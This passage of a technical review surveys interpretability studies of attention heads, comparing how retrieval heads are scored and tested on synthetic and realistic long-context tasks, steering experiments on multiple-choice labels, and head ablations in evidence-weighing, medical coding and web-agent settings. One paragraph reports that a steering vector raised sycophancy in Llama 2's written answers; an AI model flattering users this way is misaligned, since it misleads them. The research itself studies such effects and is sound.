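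Results on reasoning are harder to interpret. When Wu and colleagues masked 100 retrieval heads, accuracy with a written chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 45.1% to 2.0%. But masking 100 random heads also lowered it, to 21.3%, so much of the loss was general damage. They also report that masking has little effect when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. GSM8K is weak evidence for this, because accuracy without a chain of thought was only about 2.5% before masking. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is better evidence, because accuracy there started at 57% and stayed above 50%.

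#### What the test leaves out

The copying score does not count paraphrase. Suppose the needle mentions a sandwich and the model answers "have lunch in the park". A head that attends to "sandwich" while the model writes "lunch" scores nothing for that token, even if the model needed that head to write "lunch". The test also leaves out inference, where the answer follows from the text but does not appear in it, and questions with several hops, where the reader needs one fact to know which fact to look for next.

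The conference version of the paper claims that retrieval heads also contribute to paraphrasing, and supports this with a few examples in which masking 100 of them ruins the output while masking 100 random heads does not. But some of the ruined outputs are barely coherent, with phrases such as "murmurous shapes say colossal tales", so the heads may matter for writing in general as well as for finding the right passage.

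Even on the needle test, the list of heads depends on how researchers score them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a quicker score, which counts how often a head attends most to the needle at the position where the answer begins. In an OLMo model, the rank correlation between this score and a stricter copying score was only 0.54. The lists from two detectors shared about 36% of their entries in a Qwen model (Jaccard index 0.22) and about 64% in OLMo (0.47).

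A single ranking of heads also doesn't show how retrieval changes during an answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that different heads retrieve at different steps of the same answer, and that other heads cannot replace those active at a given step. A head that is essential for one token could therefore have a low average score.

### Synthetic and real versions of three tasks

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, varied the realism of the task systematically. They wanted to know why training on artificial long documents sometimes prepares a model for real ones and sometimes doesn't. They took three tasks with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens:

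- MDQA asks a question whose answer is in one of many paragraphs.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require three facts from different documents, each leading to the next.
- SummHay Citation gives the model ten documents and a statement, and asks which two documents support it. The documents may paraphrase the statement heavily.

For each task they built four synthetic versions by varying the needle and the haystack. The needle was either realistic or simplified, for instance with four-character codes in place of real names. The haystack was either varied text or repeated filler such as "The grass is green." They also built a fifth, purely symbolic version. In the symbolic MuSiQue, for example, the context is a list of dictionaries, and a typical question is "What is the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ?"

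Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 separately on each version, changing only the attention heads, and tested every model on the real task. The F1 scores for Llama were as follows:

| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Realistic needle, varied haystack | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Realistic needle, repeated filler | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
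| Simplified needle, varied haystack | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Simplified needle, repeated filler | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Real data gave the best results for Llama, but more realistic synthetic versions did not reliably do better than less realistic ones. On MDQA, the most realistic version did worst and left the model below its untrained score, while the symbolic version nearly tied for best. On SummHay Citation, the symbolic version did worst. For Mistral, the symbolic version did worst on both tasks. The best synthetic version for Mistral, which put simplified needles in a varied haystack, scored 0.31 on MDQA and 0.38 on SummHay Citation, compared with 0.64 and 0.40 for real data. On MuSiQue, Mistral's best synthetic score was 0.23. Zhao and colleagues report its score with real data as 0.20 in their main results but 0.31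 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether real or synthetic data did better.

#### Which heads the models used

To compare heads, Zhao and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model on the kind of data it was trained on. They used the copying score but counted only tokens in the answer. They treated any head with a score above zero as a retrieval head, which is much looser than the original threshold of 0.1.

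On MuSiQue, the Llama model trained on real data had 129 retrieval heads. The model trained on realistic needles in repeated filler had 112, and about 85 of them (76%) were among the 129. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 14 of Llama's 1,024 heads. The model trained on simplified needles in the same filler had 74 retrieval heads, and 82% of them were among the 129. The retrieval heads in the models trained on synthetic data were therefore mostly a subset of those in the model trained on real data.

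Real data that covered only some kinds of question had the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues used only the real MuSiQue questions about certain relations, the model had only 55 retrieval heads, nearly all of them among the 129. Its F1 was 0.32, lower than the 0.41 from the best synthetic data, so the variety of examples may matter as much as their realism.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether models that used more of the real task's heads did better on that task. For each training set, they calculated recall, the share of the real task's heads that the model also used, and correlated it with F1 on the real task.

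| Rank correlation of recall with F1 | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The relationship is strong on SummHay Citation and almost absent on MDQA, and each correlation rests on only five to eight training sets. A model with more retrieval heads also tends to include more of the right ones by chance. For Llama on SummHay Citation, ranking the five synthetic training sets by the number of retrieval heads in each model (65, 53, 40, 31 and 30) gives the same order as ranking them by F1, so the perfect correlation doesn't show that it matters which heads a model uses.

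A second measure accounts for the strength of the scores. Zhao and colleagues treated the scores of all heads as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for the real and synthetic versions, which is 1 when the two are proportional. This similarity was strongly related to F1, although models with equal similarity still varied widely in F1. It exceeded 0.66 for most synthetic versions but was lower for the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and SummHay Citation.

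By the same measure, MDQA and MuSiQue, which both require copying an answer from the text, had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral. SummHay Citation was less similar to both MDQA (0.44 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral) and MuSiQue (0.59 in Llama and 0.69 in Mistral).

On SummHay Citation, changing the score had a larger effect than changing the task. The answer in this task is a document number, so the copying score picks out heads that attend to that number. Zhao and colleagues added a second score for heads that retrieve tokens from the supporting passage. The two sets of scores had a similarity of only 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral. The heads that retrieve the evidence appear to be almost entirely different from those that copy the answer, and a copying score misses the evidence heads when the evidence and the answer are in different places.

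#### Why the right heads are not enough

Zhao and colleagues investigated why a model trained on synthetic data still does worse on the real task even when the synthetic task engages the right heads. They used activation patching between models instead of between prompts. On the same test question, they replaced the outputs of selected heads in a model trained on synthetic data with those from the model trained on real data. They compared three groups of equal size: heads that both models used for retrieval, heads that only the real-data model used, and random heads.

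In the clearest case, Llama trained on symbolic MDQA, patching 71 shared heads raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching random heads raised it only to 0.50, and patching heads found only with real data lowered it to 0.43. The model trained on symbolic data was therefore using relevant heads, but their outputs were less useful than they could have been. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training also changes earlier parts of the model, so the same heads receive different inputs.

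They conclude that the right retrieval heads are necessary but not sufficient for good performance. The evidence that they are not sufficient is fairly strong, since models with similar heads differed in F1 and better outputs from the same heads often improved it. The evidence that they are necessary comes from the correlations above and from masking tests, in which removing the top heads hurt performance more than removing random ones. The near-zero correlations on MDQA fit poorly with the claim that the heads are necessary.

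The patching results were also less consistent than the MDQA example suggests. For Llama, patching the shared heads gave the best result of the three groups in 11 of 17 comparisons and tied in one. In another MDQA comparison, patching random heads gave the best result, raising F1 from 0.41 to 0.70. The shared heads had higher retrieval scores than the heads found only with real data, about four times as high in the symbolic MDQA case. Patching them may therefore have worked better because they are stronger retrieval heads, rather than because they are shared. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all modules instead of only the attention heads, patching the shared heads gave the best result in six settings, and patching the heads found only with real data did so in seven.

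Researchers usually locate heads in a fixed model and test them on another task. Zhao and colleagues instead compared models with different training, each scored on different data, so a difference between two lists of heads may come from the training or the data. Comparing the same head across models is reasonable, because Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and their fine-tuned versions. But Zhao and colleagues' study shows which heads a task engages in a model trained on that task, and a synthetic task could engage different heads in a model without that training.

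### Scoring heads by attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, changed both the task and the score in fixed models. They argued that copying from a synthetic haystack is a poor match for how models find information in practice. Their score ignores the answer and measures how much attention a head gives to the relevant documents while the model reads the question:

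QRscore(h) = (1 / |q|) · Σ A_h(t → s), summed over question tokens t and tokens s in the relevant documents

Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question and A_h(t → s) is the attention that head h gives from t to s. If a question has ten tokens and the head puts 30% of its attention from each one on the relevant documents, the head scores 0.3. The researcher needs to know which documents are relevant but doesn't need an answer, so a head that finds a paraphrase can still score well.

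Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over small sets of realistic examples. One set had 70 single-hop questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Another had 128 questions from Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the new top 32 heads included only 8 of the top 32 by the copying score, and the two top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Random lists of these sizes would share 1 and 4 heads on average. Three separate samples of 128 Natural Questions examples gave top-64 lists that shared 51 to 53 heads, so sampling explains only a small part of the difference.

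Zhang and colleagues then masked each set of top 32 heads and ran the needle test. Masking the new heads caused almost complete failure, while masking the original ones caused a much smaller decline. The heads chosen on real chat histories mattered more for the needle test than the heads chosen on the needle test itself. This is evidence of ablation transfer from the realistic task to the synthetic one, although the new score may explain much of the result.

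#### Reasoning and re-ranking

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to select passages from a long text. They split the text into passages, ranked them by the attention the chosen heads gave them, and passed only the highest-ranked ones to the model. They tested this method, using heads found on LongMemEval, on the multi-hop part of that benchmark and on CLIPPER, in which the model checks claims about whole books.

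For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised final accuracy by more than 10% on both benchmarks compared with giving the model the whole text. On CLIPPER, the top five passages chosen by the selected heads included 97.0% of the relevant evidence, compared with 90.0% for Stella, a dedicated retrieval model, and 95.4% for a method that uses the attention of all heads. Final accuracy was 44.4% with the selected heads, 39.6% with Stella and 42.3% with all heads.

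Better retrieval did not always produce better answers. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, selecting ten passages raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 28.1% to 48.6%, but selecting five on CLIPPER gave 24.4%, slightly below the 25.2% for the whole text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models are limited more by how well they use the evidence than by how well they find it.

For re-ranking, they took heads found on Natural Questions and tested them on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from different fields. They measured nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 with the selected heads and 48.5 with all heads, so selecting heads on one dataset improved re-ranking on others, but only slightly. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the method scored 50.1, below the 51.9 of a slower method in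 which the model sorts the passages over many separate calls.

These tests show that the heads' attention contains useful information about relevance. The researchers read the attention without altering it, so the tests don't show that the model needs the heads to answer questions.

#### Separating the task from the score

Zhang and colleagues also applied their score to the needle test, so different scores can be compared on the same task. The results below all use 16 heads. They are reported as nDCG@10 on shuffled passages for BEIR and as the percentage of relevant evidence retrieved for LongMemEval.

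| Score and task used to choose heads | Llama 8B, BEIR | Llama 8B, LongMemEval | Qwen 7B, BEIR | Qwen 7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Question attention, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Question attention, Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| Question attention, LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

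Changing only the score added 1.9 to 9.0 points. Keeping the new score and also replacing the needle test with a realistic task added another 0.3 to 3.5 points. The task mattered most when the researchers chose heads on LongMemEval and tested them on other questions from the same benchmark. For Llama, changing the task in this way added 2.2 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points from changing the score. When the realistic task and the test came from different sources, changing the task added at most 1.2 points.

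The comparison gives the new score an advantage because the retriever ranks passages by the same quantity that the score uses to choose heads. A head could be important for answering and still rank passages badly, for instance if it attends to the evidence only while the model writes the answer. The experiment also does not test the copying score on a realistic task, so it cannot show whether better data would have helped that score.

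Heads that find the relevant passage may still do so by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) found that the retrieval heads it had detected in several models look up the question's tokens in the context. Masking 16 of these heads in Llama lowered its score on a test with several needles from 82.5 to 54.4, so the model relied on them. But the heads missed evidence that shared no token with the question. Suppose one line of the context sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 to X1, and the question asks which variables hold 12345. A search for the number finds the first line but not the second.

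#### A later use of the same heads

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the heads found on Natural Questions, unchanged, during generation. Before each new token, the method averages the attention of these heads, picks out the parts of the context that receive the most, and increases the attention of all heads to those parts. At a length of 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-document tasks.

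In an ablation at 64,000 tokens, accuracy on LongBench v2 was 43.4% without the method, 47.0% with 16 random heads and 51.2% with the chosen 16, so random heads achieved nearly half of the gain. On a synthetic task that requires following a path through a graph, random heads raised accuracy only from 19% to 20%, while the chosen heads raised it to 33%. Ye and colleagues describe this as strong transfer between tasks, but because the method changes the attention of every head, the transfer is of the chosen heads' usefulness as a guide to relevant text.

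### Scoring what a head writes

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested the copying score on a harder task, a combination that Zhang and colleagues had not tried. They used NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the question and the needle have few or no words in common. For instance, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The model has to connect the tower with the city to answer "Yuki".

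A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the model writes "Yuki", but this adds nothing to its copying score because the tokens differ. The highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, so the model would have no retrieval heads by the original threshold of 0.1.

#### The LOCOS score

Gema and colleagues proposed a score, LOCOS, that also takes into account what a head writes to the residual stream. For each token j in the context, they calculate how much the head's output from that token directly raises the logit of the correct answer:

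φ_j = α_j · (u · W v_j)

Here α_j is the attention the head gives to token j, v_j is the vector it reads there, and W is the matrix that converts this vector into the head's output. The vector u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. In an example from the paper, one head gives 30% of its attention to "Eiffel Tower", but its output does not point towards "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Another gives only 8% but writes in the direction of "Yuki", and its φ is 1.3. A score based on attention alone would rank the first head higher.

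They then subtract the contribution of an equally long stretch of ordinary context. For a needle of n tokens in a context of N tokens,

LOCOS = average of [ Σ φ_j inside the needle − (n / (N − n)) · Σ φ_j outside it ]

The average covers all correct answer tokens in the trials the model gets right. In another example from the paper, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure is 0.23, and subtracting it from 4.7 leaves 4.47. This subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit equally from anywhere in the text.

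LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it gives low scores to heads that work by passing information to later heads, as many in the indirect-object circuit do.

#### Harder prompts with the old score

Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families and ablated the top ones on 800 new NoLiMa trials. They ablated a head by substituting an average for the vector that determines where it attends, so that its attention no longer depended on the current text. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one.

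| Ranking used for Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L after ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Copying score on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| LOCOS on NoLiMa | 0.000 |

With the copying score, moving to the harder task made the ranking worse, even though the heads were then tested on that same task. Ablating the top five heads from this ranking slightly raised ROUGE-L, to 0.428. The score still required literal copying, and the few token matches that remain on NoLiMa are probably weak evidence of which heads find the answer.

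Unlike the copying score, LOCOS uses the head's output and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these changes, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but replaced φ with plain attention. For Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads from this ranking lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, compared with 0.337 for the copying score and 0.000 for LOCOS. Removing the requirement for matching tokens and adding the comparison thus account for more than half of the difference between the two scores, and using the head's output accounts for the rest.

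The benefit of including the output varied between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where ROUGE-L fell to 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with attention alone, and small in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B the attention score did better, lowering ROUGE-L to 0.118 after 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues therefore present reliability across models as the main advantage of LOCOS.

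Their four main rankings (LOCOS, the two copying rankings and a random one) also don't include LOCOS on the ordinary needle test. The Qwen3-8B results show that the harder task was not enough without a better scoring method, but they don't show whether that method would have worked as well on the ordinary test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, using a better scoring method on the ordinary needle test produced most of the improvement.

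#### Is LOCOS circular?

LOCOS chooses heads that raise the answer's logit, so Gema and colleagues tested whether ablating other heads that contribute strongly to that logit would also lower ROUGE-L. They ablated 50 heads from the bottom of the ranking, whose contributions come mostly from outside the needle, and ROUGE-L stayed close to its original level. Ablating the top heads left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts largely intact, so these heads are not simply important for every task.

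Ablating these heads also reduced performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. This suggests that literal and non-literal retrieval share some heads, and that a score that doesn't require copying can find heads for both.

The ranking is more reliable for the group than for individual heads. LOCOS and activation patching shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and only three in Gemma-3-12B.

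#### Transfer to other long-context tasks

Gema and colleagues then ablated the top 50 heads and measured accuracy on MuSiQue and BABILong, two benchmarks they had not used to score the heads. BABILong requires a model to follow an object through movements scattered across a long story. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across all six models and both benchmarks, ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of 12 cases, so general damage cannot explain drops of this size.

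Transfer was weaker in other models. Disabling LOCOS heads caused a drop of at least 0.10 in 8 of the 12 cases and did the most damage of any group in only 6. On MuSiQue, disabling heads from the ordinary needle test did more damage than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. Gema and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions need both literal and non-literal retrieval, so a ranking based on NoLiMa may omit some of the copying heads that MuSiQue requires.

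BABILong gave the opposite result. Ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while ablating the heads from the ordinary needle test slightly raised it in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The story mentions each location many times, so copying a location from the text is not enough to answer. Which ranking was better therefore depended on both the model and the target task. Gema and colleagues recommend combining several detectors when deciding which heads' stored context to compress, since a policy based on LOCOS alone could discard information that heads in the middle layers need.

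## Experiments that change the answer format or the size of the answer set

A researcher can test whether heads found with a small answer set only handle that kind of answer by keeping the question the same and changing how the model has to answer. Heads that still matter after the change probably contribute to the target behaviour, while those that stop mattering were probably helping to produce the original kind of answer.

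### The same judgement with different letters

The most direct evidence comes from steering, which pushes a model towards an answer by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

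Each vector was built from the average difference in activations between situations with different labels, while A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The letters were then reassigned and the vectors kept fixed. If A now stands for "expected", a vector that pushes towards "expected" should raise the score of A if it works through the meaning, or of C, the original letter, if it works through the letter.

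The table gives the average change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its alternative, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| What A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
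| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original assignment of letters to meanings, the letter shift and the meaning shift are identical, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. Averaging over all six assignments separates them if the two influences add, because each letter then carries each meaning equally often. The average shift is 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning, and their sum of 4.6 is close to the original 4.63. By this estimate, about 78% of the effect followed the letters.

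In these tests A always came first, so the vector's effect might have depended on an option's position in the list instead of its letter. To check this, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, treating Z and 3 as equivalent to C. The results differed by model.

| Model | Shift towards the meaning | Shift towards the symbol | Shift towards the position |
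|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol mattered more than the position in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. The effect was strongest for the letters that Gao and colleagues used to build the vector. In Mistral, the effect was 4.68 with A, B and C, 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and 0.32 with numbers.

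The letter effect depended on building the vectors from activations just before the answer, when the model had already read the options. Vectors built from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had almost no letter effect or meaning effect, so building them earlier did not isolate the judgement.

#### The test with attention heads

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with an intervention on attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output to predict the label, selected the 32 or 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a vector only to those heads' outputs. Under the five new assignments, the shift towards the original letter stayed between 6.26 and 7.34, while the shift towards the meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71. By the same averaging, about nine-tenths of the effect followed the letters.

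These figures cover Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Gao and colleagues left out Llama because altering its heads didn't raise the target score even with the original letters. Llama's best head still predicted the label with 78.5% accuracy, so a head can carry information about an answer without being a useful place to intervene.

This is good evidence that a set of heads chosen with one assignment of letters may control the letters more than the judgement. It doesn't show that every search would find such heads, since Gao and colleagues chose the heads and built their vectors with the original assignment. A search that mixed the assignments might have favoured different heads.

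Whether the letter or the meaning had the larger effect also depended on the dataset. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the letter again had the larger effect on average, except in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning had the larger effect under all five new assignments. The choice of layer may explain some of this difference. For three of the four models, Gao and colleagues steered near the middle of the network on Social Chemistry 101, but about three-quarters of the way through on the other two datasets. When they steered halfway through on NormBank, the meaning also had a slightly larger effect than the letter.

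#### Multiple choice and free text

A separate experiment measured how published steering vectors for two Llama 2 models affected multiple-choice scores and free-text answers. The vector for refusing requests greatly increased the model's preference for the refusing option in multiple choice, but did not make its written answers more likely to refuse. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not raise the multiple-choice score but raised the sycophancy of written answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. Results from a constrained format can therefore overstate or understate an intervention's effect on ordinary writing.

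### From symbols to sentences

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether heads found with meaningless symbols also matter for weighing evidence in ordinary language. Each symbolic prompt contained 200 letters, a mix of Bs and Cs whose proportions varied. They measured how much the logit difference between two answer words changed when the prompt went from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and called this the count effect. Neither answer was correct, so the task lacked the deterministic rule that researchers usually want in a proxy.

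They searched for small sets of heads where ablating the heads removed the count effect, and replacing their outputs with their averages from the opposite count reproduced it.

In the natural-language task, the model read 16 reports and had to judge whether more of them supported one state than another. For instance, "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open". Each state word appeared equally often, so the model could not find the answer by counting words. Li and colleagues asked each question in both directions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right only half the time.

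They then compared sets of eight heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Before any ablation, the model answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. The test questions used states and wordings that had not appeared in the search.

| How Li and colleagues chose the eight heads | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the evidence effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| On natural-language prompts | 15.2 | 73% |
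| On symbolic prompts with yes/no answers | 8.2 | 43% |
| At random from the same layers | 0.8 | 6% |

Ablating the heads chosen on symbols caused about half as much damage as ablating those chosen on language, once the loss from ablating random heads was subtracted. This is partial ablation transfer. In a larger test on Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2, ablating heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points. That test used one random seed to choose the heads and included no confidence intervals for the model averages.

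#### Why the shared yes or no matters

Li and colleagues caution that these results don't distinguish shared processing of evidence from shared processing of the answer. Both tasks require a "yes" or "no" answer. A head might combine the reports or symbols into a judgement, or turn a judgement made elsewhere into "yes" or "no". Ablating either kind of head would lower accuracy on both tasks. The effects of ablation would differ on a task with the same evidence and another answer format, but the natural-language test did not include one.

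The symbolic task gives some indication of how much the answer words matter. Li and colleagues chose heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then tested the same heads with other answer pairs.

| Answer pair | Count effect removed by the original heads | Count effect removed by heads chosen for this pair | Jaccard index of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 77% | 81% | 0.61 |
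| A/B | 70% | 86% | 0.39 |
| cat/dog | 38% | 64% | 0.24 |

The original heads did almost as well as newly chosen ones for "yes" and "no", but much worse for "cat" and "dog". A wider scan covered 256 answer pairs under four orderings of the symbols. A fixed set both removed at least 85% of the count effect and passed the patching threshold in only 6% of cases. Those thresholds are strict, so many of the other sets may still have had some effect. Even so, the results suggest that the heads depend considerably on the answer words.

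The search method may contribute to this. It first ranks heads by how directly their output at the last token favours one answer word over the other, and it tests them only at that position. Ablating the chosen heads at the symbols, rather than at the last token, removed at most 6% of the count effect. The search could therefore miss a head that gathers evidence earlier in the prompt and passes it on.

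*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity, using same-answer and same-computation controls to distinguish heads that transfer a computation from heads that transfer information tied to an answer. Among the heads it tested, a head could be necessary on one prompt without its output carrying the computation cleanly to another. For the evidence task, a same-answer control might copy a head's output from an unrelated question whose answer is also "yes". If that changed the answer as much as copying from another evidence question, the head would probably be carrying the "yes".

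### Choosing from thousands of codes

A large answer set doesn't necessarily make each head's effect harder to measure if the model builds its answer from a series of small choices. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studies how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 possible codes, and the model reasons in text before giving its final list. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each character is a separate choice.

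Saha Roy distinguishes three kinds:

- The chapter decision is the first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area.
- A character decision is any later character, apart from the full stop.
- The contrastive decision is the character at which a code departs from a similar one named earlier, such as the 9 in N18.9 after the model has mentioned N18.1.

The measure for each decision is a version of the logit difference that allows several alternatives:

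margin = logit(chosen character) − log Σ exp(logit of each alternative)

For the chapter decision, the alternatives are the other 24 letters used in the code list. For a later character, they are the characters that would lead to another listed code. A contrastive decision has only one alternative, so the margin is the ordinary logit difference.

Saha Roy also corrected for heads that affect letter scores throughout the text. At random points in the prose, where the model was not choosing a code, the procedure still found 591 heads with consistent effects on the score of a randomly chosen letter. Subtracting each head's effect at those points eliminated these false positives, although heads specialised for writing codes could remain.

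#### Different heads within one answer

For each kind of decision, Saha Roy ranked the model's 1,600 heads and ablated the top eight. In a second test, Saha Roy copied the outputs of those eight heads into another patient's summary, replacing the same heads' outputs at a point where the model had made a different choice.

| Decision | Margin removed by ablating eight heads | Margin restored in another summary |
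|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 62% | 67% |
| Character | 78% | 48% |
| Contrastive | 63% | 69% |

Eight random heads had almost no effect in either test. Any two of the three top-40 lists shared 24 to 26 heads, compared with one expected by chance. One head in the last layer ranked first for all three decisions, but head 11 in layer 30 ranked second for the contrastive decision and about 1,500th for the chapter decision. Head 11 attends to earlier mentions of the similar code, and blocking that attention removed its effect.

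The name "contrastive" may suggest more deliberation than usually occurs. Saha Roy checked 181 of these decisions and found that the model had considered and rejected the earlier code in only 35% of them. In 55%, it was working through neighbouring codes in the list. The heads may therefore help the model move from one listed code to the next as well as choose between diagnoses.

The model also agreed poorly with the recorded codes (micro-F1 of 0.168, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results show which heads produce the model's choices, but not which heads make a diagnosis correct.

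Different heads matter before the model writes the code. Saha Roy interrupted the reasoning at earlier points and made the model name a code immediately. For 36% of chapter decisions, the model became able to give the right letter during the reasoning after the previous code, typically seven tokens before it wrote that letter. The top eight heads responsible for this included none of the top eight that mattered at the letter itself, and the two top-40 lists had only nine heads in common. The heads that mattered earlier in the reasoning were mostly in the middle layers and attended more to the discharge summary.

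A search restricted to the answer token would have missed most of these earlier heads. But ablating them while leaving the written reasoning in place had a much smaller effect on the final letter than on the forced answer. The later heads can apparently recover most of the choice from the text the model has already written.

#### A shorter list of candidates

Saha Roy repeated the analysis with a list of about 1,550 codes instead of 5,651. For each kind of decision, 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads stayed the same. With the full list, the top 40 heads from two random halves of the patients typically had 35 to 38 in common, so the change was larger than sampling variation. But the shorter list also shortened the prompt from about 106,000 tokens to 30,000, and the model wrote new reasoning for each summary.

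Removing one sentence from the instructions, while keeping the full list, changed the top heads about as much as using the smaller list did. In that test, which used only 30 summaries, 33 of the top 40 heads stayed the same for the chapter decision and 31 for the contrastive one. The size of the answer set therefore seems to matter little here, as long as the model writes the answer in the same way. With the smaller list, however, the top eight heads for the chapter decision restored only 47% of the margin, down from 67%.

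#### How well the estimates matched exact interventions

To screen so many heads, Saha Roy used a first-order estimate of each head's effect, the same approximation as in attribution patching. Saha Roy also ablated every head to measure its exact effect on ten chapter decisions in one summary. The estimates correlated at only 0.36 with the exact effects, largely because a programming error left out effects that pass through later attention layers. After Saha Roy corrected the error, the correlation rose to 0.84, and the top 20 heads by estimate included 16 of the top 20 by exact effect.

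The published ranking for character decisions still uses the faulty estimates. A corrected run on 50 summaries kept 30 of the published ranking's top 40 heads but only five of its top eight. The error doesn't affect the percentages in the table above, because they come from exact interventions on the chosen sets, but a more accurate ranking might have produced stronger sets.

### When the model writes an open answer

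Localisation was much less successful in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, a model that carries out tasks on websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, and the model had to write out one of them. Of the 2,071 actions it wrote, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when looking for a car on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

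Aghzal and colleagues added noise to individual heads and amplified individual MLP blocks while the model was writing valid actions. Most of these changes had little effect. Those that caused errors mostly made the model write malformed text, whereas the errors it made without intervention were plausible actions, such as using a search box.

They then altered groups of components, measuring the share of invented actions that became valid and the share of valid actions that became invented.

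| Intervention | Invented actions repaired | Valid actions damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify all heads in layer 22 and halve three MLP blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |
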